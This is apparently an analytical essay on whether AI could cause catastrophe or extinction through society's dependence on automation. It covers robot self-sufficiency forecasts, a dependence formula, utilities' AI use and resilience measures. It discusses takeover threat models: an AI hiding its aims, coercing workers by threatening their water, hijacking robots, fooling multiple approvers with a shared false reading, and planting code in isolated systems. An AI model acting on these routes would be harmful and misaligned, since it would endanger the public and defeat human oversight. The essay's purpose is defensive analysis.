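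- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
- It would have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

These requirements weaken the link between extinction and everyday dependence on automation. None of the three scenarios relies on people dying because pumps, payments or power stations have stopped, so dependence would matter mainly because it could help an AI gain control of factories. An AI that relied on persuasion would also need people's active cooperation, whether or not they knew its purpose.

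The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about risks to humanity's survival, published a reply to the study. Its first objection is that a superintelligence might use methods the researchers never considered. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have ruled out extinction, since three scenarios don't cover every possibility. It is less useful as evidence that extinction is likely, because nobody can test an unspecified method.

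Its more important objection is that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly one in every 7,800 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, so the number of people it could kill in one attack might not matter much.

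The Dutch example shows that a country can surrender after losing a tiny share of its people. But the Germans had an army in the Netherlands to enforce the surrender, and they lost control of the country five years later. For the reply to work, an AI would need to be able to take control and keep it for as long as the killing took. People would then already be permanently disempowered, and the physical limits on a single attack are little evidence of whether an AI could bring that about.

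If an AI took centuries, many of those limits would matter much less. A remote community might survive a pandemic by closing its harbour for two years, but it couldn't hide for centuries from an AI that controlled everything around it. Today's stock of warheads may be too small to cause extinction, but the stock could grow. Even so, the AI would have to repair its own machines and supply its own electricity for all that time, with fewer and fewer people left to do the work.

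## Does an AI still need people to keep it running?

No AI today could repair its own machines or supply its own electricity. It depends on people for both, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running too. AI Impacts calls killing all humans "suicide" for the AI. How reassuring this is depends on how long AI will need people and whether the AI cares about surviving.

### From a quartz mine to a data centre

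Most large AI models run on chips called GPUs. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sketches how these chips are made and powered. Miners dig very pure quartz from specialised mines. Factories turn the quartz into thin silicon wafers, and chip factories use lithography machines to etch circuits into them. Builders construct data centres for the finished chips, and power stations supply the electricity. People work at every stage, and each stage also needs spare parts and transport.

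If everyone died tonight, the electricity would probably fail first, because power stations and grids have many parts that break and nobody would replace them. Even if one data centre kept its power, its chips would wear out. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about 5–7 years. If each chip lasted six years and their ages were evenly mixed, the centre would lose a sixth of them every year. To replace them, the AI would need to run the whole chip supply chain, including mining the quartz.

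Only a few companies can carry out each step in making advanced GPUs, and they are spread around the world. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten. New staff learn it by working beside experienced engineers, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

An AI might work out for itself how to keep running without people, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident without trying, and that it would be gambling its future if it killed everyone first. People would also probably notice a trial run, because it is much easier to detect that an AI is manufacturing chips than that it is lying about its goals.

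That is a good argument about an AI practising in secret, but companies may do the practising themselves. Cotra expects AI developers, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AIs can do it, because production would be faster and cheaper. Few people would then treat a chip factory that ran for a month without staff as a warning, because it would look like a commercial success.

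### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. She thinks AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and are more likely than not to do so within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated her in Asterisk in 2026. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AIs within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

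Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better software could make existing robots far more capable. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A robot can dance fairly easily, but to pick up a fragile object it has to apply exactly the right force, which a human hand does with the help of a huge number of touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors even to collect training data about touch. Others answer that robots could use different sensors, just as self-driving cars add radar to their cameras.

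*Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes ENPIRE, a system from NVIDIA researchers that lets physical robots run their own cycle of experiments, much as AI agents do on computers. Clark calls it a crude form of self-improvement. It supports Cotra's view that robot software is improving, but it is not evidence about robot hands.

Lee's second worry is durability. A robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot wouldn't be worth buying if it had to return to the factory every week because an elbow motor had worn out.

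Even a good robot takes time to produce in large numbers. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote about robots that delivered lunch at a university and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Brooks also writes that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work at first. Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of good robots doubled every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said reliability is much harder to predict. About ten years ago, Waymo's software could already handle 99% of situations, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

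Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten know-how. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know unwritten details, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answered that future AIs may already have been trained on this knowledge, because companies can profit from automating the work, and that they may also be good enough at learning to start an unfamiliar task badly and improve by trial and error.

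Lee wasn't sure how profitable it would be to replace the remaining workers in chip factories. He assumed that the factories had already automated most of their routine work and kept people mainly to fix faults, so replacing them might save little more than their wages. Cotra replied that demand for AI chips will soon outgrow what TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, can make, which is a strong reason to automate how new factories are built and run. Her answer is more convincing for chip factories than for the thousands of less prominent companies that supply them. She expects general-purpose robots to do most of the suppliers' work, so this part of her forecast still depends on those robots.

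Finally, Cotra thinks AI might not need humanoid robots. In her view, an AI far more intelligent than any scientist could direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find some such technology, but that it might take decades to develop. Nobody can test either view yet, so this part of the disagreement may last longest.

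Neither forecast comes from a formal model. Lee relies on how slowly earlier machines spread, whereas Cotra expects AI itself to speed up the engineering. Lee's evidence is therefore stronger for robots that human engineers develop at the usual pace than for robots that AI helps develop faster.

### How many robots are there?

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, and the federation forecasts that they will install 806,000 in 2029.

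Humanoid robots are far rarer. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) reports that the federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use that year, and many weren't yet doing productive work. Production rose sharply in 2026, but estimates vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts for the first half of the year, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

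The higher worldwide count comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), which expected shipments of more than 50,000 humanoid robots for the whole year. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) that the firm had counted over 38,000 by the end of September. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* gives an official Chinese forecast that over 100,000 humanoids will be made in China in 2026.

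Lee told Asterisk that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. By that test, the 2026 figures are some evidence for Cotra. But few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps a data centre running. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% of shipments in the first half of the year and warehousing at 5%. In the third quarter, it still described both as at the proof-of-concept stage.

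Large manufacturers are also still buying specialised machines. Toyota may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, and La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that most would be conventional industrial equipment rather than humanoids. This fits Lee's expectation that companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised robots and hire a person for the rest.

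That last 1% matters a great deal for self-sufficiency. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing every human from any major sector would still cut its output to zero. A combine harvester greatly increases what one farmer can harvest, but it harvests nothing without a farmer. She calls the point at which machines can first produce something on their own "adequacy". Factories can have five million robots doing an enormous amount of work and still not have reached adequacy.

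Durability also affects how many robots an AI would have. Suppose companies ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double production every year. They would ship about 51 million in 2036, bringing the total made to about 100 million. Most of those could be working at once if each robot lasted several years, but only about a million could if each wore out after a week.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast robots could multiply once AIs could run the factories. One of its methods starts from American manufacturers' output in 2022, which was worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. This suggests that physical capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. It stresses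 that these estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that AIs can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, which is much of what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

### Robots that an AI could turn against people

Robots could be dangerous long before they could replace everyone. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from hostile control. They count driverless cars and drones as robots. The attacker in their scenarios could be a foreign state, a criminal group or a rogue AI.

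In one of these imagined scenarios, an attacker uses hijacked robots, vehicles and drones to carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Driverless cars block the roads to keep emergency services away, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports provide a third of the country's container shipping capacity. The attack would be terrible, but it would kill far fewer than millions of people, and someone would first have to supply the explosives.

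In the aftermath of this scenario, people would stop trusting the robots, but there might not be enough trained workers to repair the damage if robots had taken over their jobs. Replacing workers with robots therefore reduces AI's need for people while making it harder for people to manage without AI.

Vermeer and colleagues think general-purpose robots are riskier than specialised ones, because a hijacker can do more with them. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can't open a valve. They suggest giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, and allowing software updates only while it is plugged into an authorised charging station. These limits would also keep an AI dependent on people for longer. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, so companies would have to give up some of the benefits.

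### An AI that uses people's labour

In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI doesn't have to replace human workers before it takes control. They guess that it could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. It could use our computers and take over our industrial machines, then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. They compare this to early humans, who started with nothing and eventually built an industrial civilisation.

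This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would have to build everything from scratch. But it leaves open how the AI would keep people working during the transition, which could last years if Lee is right about robots. This matters less if the transition is short, and Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a superintelligence that would get through it quickly.

In the transition Cotra and Lee discussed, people would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them exactly what to do. A worker wouldn't need to understand a machine if the AI could see it and say which screw to turn. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Forethought describes a similar stage and expects it to come before fully automated factories, because it requires better AI but not better robots. It estimates very roughly that directing people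 this way could raise physical output tenfold. Companies might therefore introduce the arrangement themselves, without an AI seizing control.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't dispute it. Cotra asked whether millions of robots might one day need only thousands of people to help them. Lee didn't think so, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a robot at a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Other people climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

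If an AI needs tens of millions of workers in many countries, it has to control or fool a large part of the world economy, but if it needs a few thousand, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number of people needed over time. Nobody seems to have done this, so even the present figure is a guess.

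### Which AIs would this stop?

The need for human labour restrains an AI only if it plans ahead, wants to survive and understands what it depends on. An AI like that has a strong reason not to kill everyone while it still needs people. The RAND team that studied extinction similarly listed the ability to operate without human support among the things an AI would need to cause it.

A faulty system has no such reason. The cost-cutting grid AI in the earlier example doesn't take its own future into account, and the blackout it causes would cut power to its own data centre as well as the hospitals. The same is true when many copies of one AI fail together. In these cases, the AI's dependence on people affects what happens to it afterwards but doesn't prevent the harm.

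An AI could also understand the danger to itself and not care. An agent that wants only a high score on today's test isn't concerned with who will make GPUs in six years. AI Impacts accepts that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, but adds that an AI without them would have less reason to seek control of the world or kill everyone. The lack of such goals makes deliberate extinction less likely, but not accidents or harm that the AI causes while pursuing something short-term. AI Impacts also mentions that some people commit murder-suicide, so intelligence doesn't guarantee an interest in survival.

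The hardest case is a careful AI that harms many people but keeps enough others working to maintain it. Suppose it needs 40 million workers, about one person in 200. In principle, it could let billions die and still have enough. In practice, it would need many more than 40 million people, because the workers would depend on others for food, medicine and tools, and would be unlikely to work well while their families starved. But a catastrophe as defined here could kill ten million people, about one in 800, and still leave far more people than the AI needs.

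The AI's method of attack would also matter. A long blackout would kill engineers as well as other people and shut down data centres, so an AI that needed both would have a reason to avoid causing one, or to spare the regions where it ran. It would risk less by attacking a region that supplied none of its chips or electricity. An AI's dependence on people could therefore protect some of them much better than others, and might protect the poorest least.

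An AI also doesn't need to kill anyone to do lasting harm. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could kill everyone and itself without robots, or rule by enslaving people, but would need independent robotic infrastructure to rule a world without people. An AI could therefore permanently disempower people while depending on a large human workforce, provided that the workers can't use their position to regain control.

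### Work under threat

Suppose an AI controls a region's water supply and threatens to cut it off unless the staff of a power station keep its data centre running. If they comply, they cooperate actively and knowingly, and the AI couldn't keep running without them, but it would be strange to say they consented. They have even less choice than Hume's passenger, because refusing would also hurt their neighbours.

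Coercion comes in degrees. Many people would fall between a worker whom the AI has threatened to kill and one who knowingly stays for a large bonus. For example, someone might dislike the work but be unable to find another employer because AIs run most workplaces.

A catastrophe that relied on threatened workers would therefore need their cooperation even though they hadn't consented, so they would still have some power to stop it. That power depends partly on their numbers, because an AI couldn't punish tens of millions of strikers without damaging its own workforce. But it might need to punish only a few to frighten the rest, and human dictatorships have kept millions of people working under threat for decades. AI Impacts thinks an AI would find it much harder to coerce or persuade all the necessary people than a small, selected group. This is probably right, although it would be easier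 for an AI that already ran their employers.

Workers would also find it hard to withhold their labour from the AI alone. For example, a power station engineer might supply the AI's data centre and a hospital through the same grid. Unless someone can disconnect the data centre separately, she can't stop supplying it without also cutting off the hospital. She may keep working for the hospital's sake, which would also keep the AI powered.

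## How much dependence is enough, and how much is there now?

Whether or not an AI still needs workers, the harm it can do by stopping a service depends on how long people can manage without that service. Four quantities largely determine this:

- **Manual fallback (m)** is measured here as a share of normal need.
- **Stocks (B)** are the supplies already in tanks, warehouses and cupboards, measured in days of full need.
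- **Repair time (R)** is the number of days until the service is back.
- **The number of sites that fail together** matters because repair crews are limited, so more failures mean a longer R.

During an outage of R days, people need R days' worth of supply. Manual work provides a share m of that, and stocks cover up to B days of the rest. The unmet need per person, in days of full supply, is therefore

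max(0, (1 − m)R − B).

Suppose a shared fault stops 100 waterworks, each needs five crew-days of repair, and there are 50 crews. The repairs take 100 × 5 ÷ 50 = 10 days. If the towns have three days of stored water and can't pump by hand, each person loses seven days' normal supply. If workers can pump 60% of the normal supply by hand, the shortfall is one day's supply, and at 70% or more there is none. If the fault stops only ten waterworks, five crews can work at each one and finish in a day, so nobody goes short even without pumping by hand.

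| Waterworks that fail | Repair time | Unmet need, m = 0 | Unmet need, m = 0.6 | Unmet need, m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 days | 7 days | 1 day | 0 |
| 200 | 20 days | 17 days | 5 days | 3 days |

In this example, shortages begin only after a certain number of failures. With no manual fallback, the first 30 failures cause no shortage, and every ten after that add a day of shortage. With a fallback of 60%, the threshold rises to 75 failures. A region that has come through many small failures without trouble therefore has little evidence of how it would handle a large one, because the small ones may never have emptied its tanks.

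Size alone doesn't make a country safer, since R depends on the ratio of failures to crews. A thousand failures with 500 crews take as long to repair as a hundred with 50. Crews from elsewhere usually help, but they aren't available when the same failure hits every region.

The simplified example assumes that need stays constant, that every site stays down until the last repair, and that crews can travel, communicate and find parts. It also assumes that people share supplies evenly, which they may not. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a line that carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and some filling stations ran out even in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by ship.

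An attacking AI could also change these quantities. If it kept half the crews from working, the threshold with no manual fallback would fall from 30 waterworks to 15. If it secretly ran the reservoirs down first, B would be close to zero before anyone noticed a fault.

Stocks (B) matter most in short outages, and manual fallback (m) matters most in long ones. In a year-long outage, raising B from three days to ten reduces the shortfall by seven days of supply, while raising m from 50% to 60% reduces it by more than 36 days. A catastrophe through infrastructure would probably require an R of months and a low m across a very large population. By contrast, Maersk operated at about 80% of normal volume for ten days after NotPetya, and two days of stocks would have covered the gap.

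### Electricity and water

Values for these quantities are hard to find, and much of the evidence comes from single organisations during a brief crisis. Repair time has the best survey data. In a 2025 survey, SANS found that organisations detected 49% of incidents affecting industrial control systems within 24 hours, but that nearly one in five incidents took more than a month to remediate. These repair times probably overstate how long customers waited, because a utility can restore service by hand long before it has cleaned its computers, as Ukraine's electricity distributors did in 2015.

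Electricity has the smallest stocks. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so automatic controls adjust power stations every few seconds. Batteries can carry part of the load for a few hours. For most households B is close to zero, and for a hospital it is the fuel in the generator's tank. Coal power stations often keep weeks of fuel on site, while most gas-fired ones burn what the pipeline delivers. Some pipeline equipment runs on electricity, so gas supplies and electricity can fail together, which made the Texas power cuts of February 2021 worse.

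Manual fallback on a grid mainly means closing breakers by hand. Operators could not balance a national grid manually, because they would have to telephone every power station every few seconds. The United States has about 3,000 electricity utilities, but many could fail in the same way because they buy control software and large transformers from the same few manufacturers.

Water is easier to store and to pump by hand. Many towns hold about a day's use in tanks, though this varies widely. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of them serving small populations, but systems with separate owners can have the same equipment. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An alarm went off, staff switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water. The hackers also reached controllers of the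 same make at other American utilities, and some of these controllers still had the manufacturer's default password.

The Aliquippa case shows that m can be close to one at a single small station, but it isn't evidence that a city could run 50 stations by hand for a month.

For water, too, the shortfall depends heavily on what counts as "need". An American uses about 300 litres a day at home, while the Sphere standards for humanitarian aid set a minimum of 15 litres for drinking, cooking and washing. A manual fallback of 5% of normal supply would meet that minimum if workers could get the water to everyone and keep it clean. A town could therefore have a large shortfall by the formula without many deaths. But firefighting and flushing sewers take far more water, and a town without them would face other dangers.

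### Payments, food and health care

Of these services, payments depend most completely on automation. No bank could keep its accounts by hand today, so the fallback is mainly cash. People in the euro area used cash for about half of in-person payments in 2024, while in Sweden the share is closer to a tenth. Cash also depends on working tills and cash machines. The card networks are highly concentrated. In June 2018, a partly failed switch in one Visa data centre caused about 5.2 million card payments across Europe to fail over ten hours. The backup centre was working, but the faulty switch prevented a clean handover to it.

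A payment failure doesn't kill anyone directly, however, and people can improvise. In 1970 a labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months. People kept writing cheques that no bank could clear, and passed them on to each other like banknotes. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. This would be harder to do among strangers in a large city who don't own chequebooks, but a government could order shops to provide food on credit.

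Warehouses and silos hold plenty of food, so the weak point is moving it. Supermarkets use software to forecast sales and reorder stock, and their shelves hold only a few days' supply of many fresh goods. The four largest chains sell about two-thirds of Britain's groceries. In June 2025 a cyberattack led United Natural Foods, which supplies Whole Foods and many other American grocers, to shut down its network. Staff sent out some orders using manual workarounds, but shelves emptied in some shops, and the company took about three weeks to restore its main systems. Shoppers could go to another shop, but if every distributor had stopped at once, they would have had to rely on the food they had at home.

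Hospitals are well practised at falling back on paper records, but paper is slow and doesn't cover everything. After a ransomware attack in May 2024, the American hospital group Ascension, which had about 140 hospitals, took more than a month to restore its electronic records. Its hospitals stayed open, though some sent ambulances elsewhere. In June 2024, an attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company in London, delayed blood tests and led hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

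Some medical supplies don't last long however much a hospital buys. Platelets, the blood component that stops bleeding, keep for about a week. For a patient on a ventilator, m is nearly zero within minutes of a power failure unless someone can pump air into the patient's lungs with a hand-squeezed bag. Suppliers can matter as much as the hospitals' own systems. In February 2024, a cyberattack stopped Change Healthcare, which handled about 15 billion medical transactions a year, and pharmacies across the United States couldn't check patients' insurance.

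These cases are all consistent with the threshold, because in each one manual work, existing stocks or unaffected competitors covered most of the need. The cases suggest that today's dependence is enough to cause severe disruption and some deaths. They don't show how close any country is to a shortage that could kill millions, because nobody has seen all the distributors or all the waterworks in a country fail for a month.

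### Where AI makes the decisions

All of these services depend on automation, but much less of that automation is AI, and general figures on AI adoption are a poor guide to how much. S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility respondents had AI agents integrated across their organisation, and another 33% had them in particular departments or projects. About a quarter of the AI projects these companies had funded in the past year aimed for full autonomy. But the survey covered all kinds of AI projects, so an agent that drafts letters could count as much as one that switches power lines. The autonomy figure also reflects companies' goals for their projects rather than how autonomous the projects are now.

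Evidence about control rooms suggests that AI mostly advises operators. ERCOT runs most of Texas's grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as supporting operators with forecasts and recommendations. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, summarises a private meeting of about 70 executives and engineers from American and European utilities, technology companies and grid operators. They agreed that the near-term opportunity was to help engineers and operators work faster, not to replace them. They also thought that the AI model itself rarely held utilities back, and that a bigger obstacle was data scattered across old, incompatible systems.

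A more detailed account from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), says that utilities are still cautious about letting AI optimise a grid by itself. California's grid operator, for example, was testing an assistant that helps staff sort through outage reports.

But they also describe an exception. Entergy Louisiana, an electricity company, uses AI and smart meter data to predict which local transformers are about to fail. The system can send out crews or reconfigure the network, and it has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes without power (about 90 minutes per outage), partly by rerouting power automatically. The AI has real operating authority, but only over small parts of a distribution network. If it stopped, the company would presumably go back to replacing more transformers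 after they failed.

SANS (2026) describes AI systems as "now connected to the control systems themselves" in an announcement of new survey results due on 5 October. The announcement is for a webcast with a security company that sells protection for such systems, and "connected" could mean anything from reading data to opening valves.

In their guidance, CISA and its partner agencies say that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in industrial systems. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, partly because problems can grow before operators notice them. The guidance is voluntary, so it is better evidence of what these agencies fear than of what utilities do. Stewart and colleagues report that the American electricity sector has no widespread regulation of AI.

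The EU's AI Act goes further, setting strict duties for AI used as a safety component in road traffic and in supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*). Developers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them, but the Act doesn't ban full automation. The duties aren't yet in force because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI until at least December 2027 (National Law Review, July 2026).

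Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching human oversight to the task. A system could balance electrical loads within milliseconds without human involvement. A person would supervise routine operation and could override it, and would have to approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service after an outage. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits themselves. This division is sensible, but the need for speed is a reason for automation, not specifically for AI. Protective relays already act in milliseconds using fixed rules, and CISA warns that AI may be too slow for some industrial processes.

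AI has had more authority in payments. For decades, banks have used trained models to spot fraud, and these models can decline a card payment in a fraction of a second with no person involved. But banks depend on them less than a town depends on its pumps, because a bank whose model failed could fall back on simpler rules, though it would lose more money to fraud until it fixed the model.

AI's share of the decisions can therefore be very different from dependence on AI. To measure that dependence, we can use the same formula but let m be the share of need that a service could meet if the AI stopped and all other automation kept working. For most pumps and power lines today, m is probably close to one. It would fall if companies removed the older automation after installing AI, which is why CISA recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

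### What makes dependence grow

Pressure to cut costs moves all four quantities in the wrong direction. Spare crews, full warehouses and duplicate equipment cost money every year but are useful only in an emergency. A company that gets rid of them looks more efficient than its competitors until something fails. Operators who no longer practise also lose the skill to take over, so m can fall even if the equipment stays the same.

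In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why spare capacity matters. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, with little slack in time or capacity, the problem spreads before people can understand it. Jackson (2026) applies this to AI agents in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that companies are adding fast and unpredictable software to systems that were already prone to such accidents, so people should expect AI accidents as a normal part of life. His evidence is mainly reports of minor incidents, such as agents deleting a company's code, so this is a reasonable warning rather than an estimate of how often serious accidents will happen.

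Shared suppliers increase the number of sites that can fail together. According to Stewart and colleagues, large electricity companies can build and test their own AI, but small ones tend to buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. One supplier, Itron, has a platform that supports more than 13 million smart devices on electricity networks, and it is adding chips to the meters so they can run AI models. Small utilities have also moved to cloud computing quickly, partly because regulators watch them less closely. Small utilities, which have fewer engineers, may therefore end up sharing more software than large ones.

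A utility may not be able to tell which parts of its AI systems other utilities also depend on. Thapa and colleagues include training data, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels in an AI system's supply chain. Two water companies that buy AI from different vendors could still fail together if both vendors adapted the same underlying model. Some staff also use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved or recorded, so even a careful list of suppliers could miss them. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A utility can therefore become dependent on AI just by replacing old equipment.

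AI and the power grid are also becoming more dependent on each other. New data centres increase demand for electricity and make it harder to predict, because their use follows computing activity instead of the weather or the time of day. Utilities then turn to AI to manage a grid that people find harder to understand. Stewart and colleagues worry that this could condition people not to understand the system at all. If that happened, a blackout that shut down the data centres could also disable the tools for restoring power.

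### What reduces it, and what that costs

In the example with 100 failed waterworks, the towns could prevent the shortage by storing ten days of water instead of three, raising manual fallback to 70%, or having 167 repair crews instead of 50. Smaller changes would also prevent it if made together, such as four days of storage, 40% manual fallback and 75 crews.

Governments have begun to push operators in this direction. In July, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australian and other agencies on isolating vital systems, as part of its CI Fortify initiative. Operators should aim to keep delivering essential services in isolation for weeks or even months, according to SecurityWeek. They should plan to do so without reliable telecommunications, internet access, vendors or upstream suppliers, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.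 The agencies had human attackers in mind, but the same preparations would help against an AI.

In the guidance itself, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its partners ask operators to find the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service and agree a target with essential customers, such as a number of gallons a day. Operators should then build points where they can cut those systems off. In one example, a fictional electricity company first ends remote access from staff homes, then from its own offices. Next, it cuts every link between its office and control networks, then the less important links to other utilities. Finally, it isolates its control systems completely.

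Isolating control systems takes more than unplugging a cable, because they often rely on the office network for services such as clocks, passwords and backups. The centre recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since testing one at a time may miss something they share. It also recommends keeping the plan on paper. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, from an American law firm, notes that some repairs rely on a licensing server. Even with a perfect backup of the control software, an engineer might find that it won't start because it can't check its licence online.

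Isolation also creates problems. Staff have to do by hand what connected systems did automatically, and the isolated systems miss security updates. Workers will carry in more files on memory sticks, which can introduce malware. During a crisis, utilities would also compete for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals, so each utility's planned repair time could be too optimistic if all of them were counting on the same people.

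The agencies don't estimate the cost of any of this, but a rough calculation shows that rehearsing manual operation can be far cheaper than staffing it permanently. Staffing one post day and night takes about five full-time workers, so a utility would need 250 people to keep 50 pump stations permanently staffed. In an emergency it could manage with 100 people working 12-hour shifts, and they could be office staff or recent retirees. Training them for two days a year would take 200 working days, or roughly one employee's year, although two days may not be enough for complicated equipment. Crowell notes that CISA wants operators to practise with drills, not just write plans.

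Stockpiles can also be fairly cheap when a whole country shares the cost. Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of basic foods and fuel, which has cost about 10 to 15 francs per resident a year. Spare parts vary more in price. A pump motor is cheap enough to keep as a spare, but a large, custom-made power transformer costs millions of dollars. Utilities can share a few spare transformers, which works well after a local accident but badly if many fail at once.

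Using several suppliers makes failures smaller but more frequent. Suppose each supplier's software fails once every 20 years, at every site that uses it. If all 100 waterworks use one supplier, a ten-day outage occurs every 20 years. If four suppliers serve 25 each, an outage occurs about every five years, but repairs take only two and a half days, and the tanks hold enough water to last that long. Crews must also learn four systems and stock four sets of parts. The benefit disappears if a component shared by all four products fails.

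A utility can also limit what its AI is able to do. Thapa and colleagues describe a "bounded deployment", in which the AI has few connections and narrow permissions, makes reversible changes, and needs human approval for certain actions. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend narrow permissions and reversible changes. CISA similarly recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing connection back in. An AI set up this way can't start a pump itself, though it can still give bad advice about one.

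Jackson argues that countries and companies that invest in resilience may do better than those that simply adopt AI first, because the cost of accidents must be subtracted from AI's benefits. That may be true over decades, but he illustrates it with hypothetical futures rather than measured savings. A water company pays the full cost of a spare pump, but much of the benefit goes to its customers and the local hospital. Companies will therefore probably buy too little resilience unless regulators require it or governments pay for it.

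### Would this stop a far more capable AI?

Many of these measures, such as isolating a network from the internet, depend on the attacker having roughly human abilities. Iran's centrifuges had no direct connection to the internet, yet Stuxnet reached them, probably on a memory stick that someone carried in. If human programmers could get past that isolation in the 2000s, it would be rash to rely on it against an AI that was much better at both programming and persuasion.

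Requiring several people to approve a dangerous action should help. If an AI had a one-in-ten chance of fooling each of three approvers, and the chances were independent, it would fool all three about once in a thousand attempts. But if all three looked at the same false reading on the same screen, its chance of fooling all of them might stay close to one in ten. The approvers need separate evidence, and a capable AI would look for whatever they had in common.

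Isolation also works only if someone orders it in time. An AI that hid until it was ready could act before operators disconnected anything, and it could leave malicious code in the systems they later isolated and trusted. Building separate networks takes years, and AI will keep improving during that time. Hand-operated controls also wouldn't stop an AI from using a pathogen.

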